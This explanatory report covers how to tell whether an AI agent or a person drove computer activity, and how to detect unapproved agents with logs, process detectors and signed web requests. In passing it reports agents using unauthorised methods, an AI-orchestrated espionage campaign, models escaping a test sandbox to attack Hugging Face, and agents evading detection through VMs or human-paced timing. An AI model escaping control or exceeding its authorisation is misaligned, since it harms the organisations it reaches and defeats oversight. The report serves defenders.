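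| Watches and intervenes if necessary | Mostly continuous | Messages to the agent during the session |
| Sets the goal and leaves | Continuous until the agent finishes or gets stuck | An opening instruction with no later messages |

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a person as "in the loop" if they approve every consequential action, "on the loop" if they intervene only in exceptional cases, and "out of the loop" if the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. Of the agent loops it studied, 36% included human approval, mainly those with destructive, financial or external actions, or actions on live systems.

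*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy. At the second-highest level, an agent that cannot continue asks a person to take over. At the highest, the system has to put itself into a safe state instead. If nothing goes wrong, a log of commands could look the same at both levels.

Some intrusions don't fit any one arrangement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack targeting 30 organizations*, the attackers automated 80–90% of the campaign and intervened at only a few critical points. The AI therefore carried out most of the actions autonomously but had less autonomy over the most important decisions.

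One of Bollinger and colleagues' experts describes another mixed case, in which a person gives an agent a broad task and the agent uses methods that nobody requested or authorised. The person is responsible for starting the activity but may not have chosen, or even known about, the step that caused the damage.

### Evidence of a person's involvement

Long, unbroken activity is some evidence of autonomy, but the 113 seconds of Sysdig's intrusion are too short to prove it. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. The user could have been watching throughout any of these turns.

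Several days of steady activity, as happened at Hugging Face, make it very unlikely that one person approved every step. But several people could work in shifts, or one person could check the agent's progress once a day and still decide what it did next.

A long gap between commands may mean that a person had to approve the next one. For example, an agent might run several harmless checks within seconds, then pause for several minutes before deleting a database. A person might have been deciding whether to allow the deletion, but a slow model or a network fault could also cause the pause.

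A lack of gaps is weaker evidence that nobody was in charge. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which a classifier reviews each tool call instead, so the agent can continue without waiting for its user. The user may still have set the goal and be ready to intervene.

Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts how to tell autonomous AI from AI directed by a person. The experts doubted that timing was reliable, because an agent could work only during office hours or split its work into steps taken at a human pace. They preferred to look for excessive thoroughness. One suggested that a person might disguise a single function in a program, while an autonomous agent might disguise the whole program. But nobody has tested this sign on real cases, and a person could tell an agent to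 be thorough.

Logs from the harness provide much more direct evidence. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes records that include the prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its result. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists a field called `decision_source`, which distinguishes users' decisions to accept or reject a tool call from those made by the configuration or by a hook, a program that runs automatically at a set point.

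These records may be incomplete or not exist at all. Niemi, writing for Elastic, notes that Claude Code sends such logs only if someone turns them on, and that by default they leave out prompts and tool-call details. In an intrusion, any logs would normally be on the attacker's machine.

A provider's logs can show whether a person sent new instructions between tool calls. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are upper bounds and mostly reflect ordinary customers, so they don't show how closely attackers supervise their agents.

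Even a record of approval doesn't prove that a person exercised control. Hsu and colleagues would reject a claim of human oversight if the logs showed that people approved actions reflexively. They suggest checking how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject what the agent proposes.

Investigators also need to compare each decision with what the agent did next. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that carried out a protected action even after a person had chosen "Reject".

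## Using these signs to monitor deployed systems

The amount of evidence needed to raise an alarm depends on how people will respond to it. A company that sends an employee a reminder can tolerate more mistakes than an investigator who names a culprit.

| Who is looking | What they decide | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation watching its own computers | Whether to approve, restrict or remove an agent | Interrupted employees, who may stop trusting the alarms | Company data goes to a service nobody has vetted |
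| A website watching its visitors | Whether to serve, slow down, question or block a visitor | A lost customer | Fraud or overload |
| An investigator after an incident | What to shut off and whom to hold responsible | An innocent employee or the wrong company gets the blame | A response too slow for an intruder that never stops |

Website operators can't see shell commands, so they can't use caps and separators as signs. An organisation monitoring its own computers can check which program issued a command, which is often better than judging the command's style.

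### Finding agents that nobody approved

Canale and Soulis built their Windows detector for companies whose employees run agents without permission. They sort the software it might find into nine classes, which leave evidence in different places:

| Class | Example | Where the evidence is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Program name, processes, network, settings, history |
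| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Program name, network, installation, settings, history |
| AI code editors | Cursor | Program name, network, installation, settings, history |
| Assistants inside other editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, settings |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six kinds of evidence |
| AI browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Program name, installation, history |
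| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Processes, network |
| Supporting software | Servers for the Model Context Protocol | Processes, settings |

The detector scans each computer once an hour. It checks network connections, command lines, records of which process started which, and environment variables (named settings that programs inherit). One such variable, `OPENAI_BASE_URL`, can redirect a program to a different model service. The detector compares what it finds with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services.

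A home-made agent won't be in the catalogue, so a general rule covers it. The detector reports a probable agent if a process is communicating with a model service and has started a shell or similar program, either directly or through another process. It never blocks anything, but if the evidence is strong enough, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

### What the test found and missed

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on 12 synthetic agents. Most were scripts that kept contacting a real model service with an invalid key while sending harmless commands to a shell. No model chose any of the actions, so the test covered the traces that agents leave but not their habits. The test also included nine harmless programs, made up of three behavioural twins, five ordinary development tasks and a loop of git commands.

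| Detector | Agents found in most of five runs | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Script interpreter with a secure connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Any program with a secure connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Full detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Besides the twins, the two behavioural rules flagged `npm install`, a routine command that downloads JavaScript packages and can run their installation scripts. The broader rule also flagged the code editor on the test computer.

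The full detector's perfect score overstates how well it works. An earlier version had flagged the git loop, and another had missed all the agents whose providers share network addresses with other websites. Canale and Soulis fixed both faults, then used the same programs in the final test. Even then, the detector found two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. The test also included only nine harmless programs, so a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such programs would still have about a 7.5% chance of flagging none of them.

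Timing could matter more in practice, because the test scans came within seconds of each agent starting. When a provider shares its addresses with other services, the detector can recognise a connection only while Windows still stores the name the program looked up. Canale and Soulis held 12 such connections open for six minutes each. The detector recognised the provider in 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one connection open. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, which avoids the problem.

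The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, a server that forwards requests. The behavioural rules caught the agent that used the relay, but they would also flag its twin.

On the test computer, the detector's findings matched a separate inventory for all nine tools on a checklist. When run with administrator rights, the detector also listed two background services as active. These services run whether or not anyone uses the application, so an agent listed as active may be doing nothing.

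### Where a command came from and what it looks like

The origin of commands is usually stronger evidence than their style, because few ordinary scripts contact a model provider between commands. But chat programs also contact providers, so the detector checks for a shell as well.

Command style may help identify an agent when the origin of its commands is hidden. An agent inside a virtual machine could escape the detector and still send batched, labelled commands to a company server that logs them. A rule based on command formatting might catch some of the agents the detector misses, but nobody appears to have tested how many.

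Better behavioural rules might also narrow the gap. Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules, and they acknowledge that finer details, such as how soon a command follows the end of a model's response, could separate agents from their twins.

### Accounts and logs that the operator controls

An organisation that runs its own agents doesn't have to infer much. It can give each agent a separate account, so that server logs identify the agent rather than the employee who started it. If each session also gets its own short-lived credential, the logs can show which session was responsible.

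For example, a server might record that session 4821 read a file at 10:32. The harness log for that session would show the tool call, the user's original request and whether anyone approved the call. If the log has no matching call, either it is incomplete or somebody else is using the credential, and both are worth investigating.

In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project would look at ways to trace an action to an agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It focuses on agents inside an organisation that can see and control them, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* by the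 law firm Hogan Lovells. It would therefore be little help in identifying an outside intruder.

These records are much less useful when an agent works with a person's credentials, because an account name doesn't identify who used the account. Coding agents often run with their user's own access rights, and a server may then record only the user's name. Stolen credentials cause the same problem. Elastic points out in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion that an intruder's commands can appear under a legitimate service account.

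An agent can also leave the environment that its operator logs. If a tool call starts a program on another machine, the harness log will show the launch but may not show what the program does afterward. A second agent started there would run in its own loop, possibly with no log. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face from an outside sandbox.

A separate record of network traffic, kept where the agent can't alter it, would at least show that data had left the system. Missing records can also be a warning. Canale and Soulis suggest an alert when a computer sends no scan summary for more than a day.

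### Signed agents on the web

Websites have a different problem, because many of the agents that visit them are working for customers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, describes agents in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) as intermediaries that hide their users from the site. It argues that blocking agents will stop working once they make up most traffic, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the company gives no figure for their current share.

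Knowing that a visitor is an agent may not be enough to decide how to treat it. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) says "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". Yet anti-abuse systems focus much of their effort on detecting automation. For this reason, a presenter at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, described agents as "guilty by association".

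Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an honest agent identify itself. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the user authorised the request. A basic signature covers only the website's name, so anyone who intercepts one could reuse it for another page on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Under the standard, an operator can't revoke a stolen key at once, because websites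 may keep accepting it until they refresh their copy of the operator's list.

An unsigned request proves nothing. It may come from a person, an ordinary script, or an agent whose operator doesn't use the system.

Most requests are still unsigned. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the IETF adopted the draft on 1 September 2026 and that Meta began signing some requests by its Muse agent around 12 October. The security company DataDome noticed the change, but saw relatively few signed requests and still needed fingerprinting to recognise the rest. Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

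A platform's signature also doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. Cloudflare now offers websites a scrambled identifier for each user of a shared agent, so a site can act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else. The IETF has begun to discuss the wider question. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF's San Francisco meeting included a session on delegation and on tracing what agents do.

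None of this helps when an agent uses a customer's own browser, where the website may record only an ordinary login. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) recommends controls on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These work whether a person or an agent is clicking, so the website's operator doesn't have to guess which it is.

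### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a company's billing server records these commands at 02:14, under the account of an employee called Priya:

```
# Find out why the invoice job failed
cd /srv/billing
tail -n 30 invoice.log
echo '--- settings ---'
cat db.env 2>/dev/null | head -20
```

The block has a comment, a separator, two caps and discarded errors. A formatting rule raises the alert from low to medium priority but doesn't block the session, because a maintenance script could look much the same. Elastic recommends using signs of an agent this way, as context for other alerts rather than grounds for blocking. The signs it lists, which come from the Hugging Face intrusion, include repeating actions that had already succeeded and following a skilled step with a malformed command.

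The last command matters more than the formatting because it reads `db.env`, which contains the password to the billing database. A separate rule about reading credentials raises the alert to high priority, and it would have done so without any separators or caps.

The analyst now checks where the commands came from. The server's records show a remote login with Priya's key from her laptop. The laptop's records show that a coding agent started the login program. The company has approved this agent, and the agent's harness log contains a tool call at 02:14 with exactly the same text. The session began at 01:50, when Priya asked the agent to find out why the invoices had failed. The agent's settings allowed it to run the command without asking her.

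The alert therefore has an innocent explanation, but the password is now in the agent's context window, and the harness has probably sent it to the model's provider. The company changes the password and stops the agent from reading that file. It also searches the database log for logins since 02:14, and would treat one from an unfamiliar address as a security incident.

If the laptop had been switched off and no harness log matched, the likeliest explanation would be that someone had stolen Priya's key. The response would depend on the records and on what the commands had reached:

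| | Only ordinary files read | Password read |
|---|---|---|
| Matching record of an approved agent | Close the alert | Change the password and restrict the agent |
| No matching record | End the session, disable the key and ask Priya | Do the same, change the password and investigate the server |

The formatting signs affected only how soon someone looked. The company can take every step in the table before it knows whether a thief was using an agent.

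The credential rule should stay active even when an approved agent started the process, as Elastic advises for such rules. Elastic also prioritizes detecting service programs that unexpectedly start a shell, use of the collected credentials, and new programs that contact unusual destinations. An intruder who hijacks an approved agent could trigger any of these alerts without changing the agent's name or formatting.

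### Keeping the rules up to date

Both kinds of evidence go out of date. Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version of their catalogue lacked some of Anthropic's network addresses. It also matched traces of a GitHub Copilot program that wasn't installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same settings folder. Formatting habits also change, as Claude's use of `sed -n` did between two releases.

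A company could run the same set of tasks after each update to a model or harness and count how often each sign appears. It would also need to know how often the signs appear in its scripts and its employees' work. It can use harness logs to label agent sessions and the job scheduler to label scripts. Sessions by people are harder to label because someone may be pasting commands from a chatbot, so the company might have to ask volunteers to work without one.

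Suppose a formatting rule flags 60 of 6,000 script sessions in a month, and 50 of those flags come from one backup job. Exempting that job would leave ten false alarms, or fewer than three a week. But an intruder who took over the job would also benefit, so the exemption should apply to the formatting rule and not to the rule about credentials. The company should test the revised rule on a later month, because the rule will look good on the sessions used to adjust it.

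Canale and Soulis recommend a trial period in which the detector reports its findings but shows no notices. They haven't yet run such a trial in a company, so nobody knows how many false alarms their detector would raise across a real workforce.

### The privacy cost

A formatting rule needs the full text of commands, which can contain passwords, customers' names and details of an employee's private life. Canale and Soulis's detector collects less, since it doesn't read prompts or file contents and it masks secrets in the command lines it records. Even so, hourly reports of an active agent can together show when an employee works.

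European data protection law requires an employer to have a legal basis for such monitoring, to collect no more data than it needs and to tell employees about it. Canale and Soulis argue that consent is rarely a suitable basis, because employees can't easily refuse, and that a company should expect to carry out a formal risk assessment. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before it introduces monitoring. An employer must therefore tell employees about a trial even if it shows no notices on the screen.

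Websites face a similar choice. Cloudflare notes that the signals used to recognise automated visitors can also track people for advertising. Signatures avoid some of this tracking if each key belongs to a service. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person.

A company could reduce the loss of privacy by recording full commands only on sensitive servers, or by counting the formatting signs on each machine and sending only the counts to its security team. It could also delete the text after a few days unless it is needed to investigate an alert. But companies sometimes discover break-ins weeks later, and by then an investigator would have the counts but not the commands.
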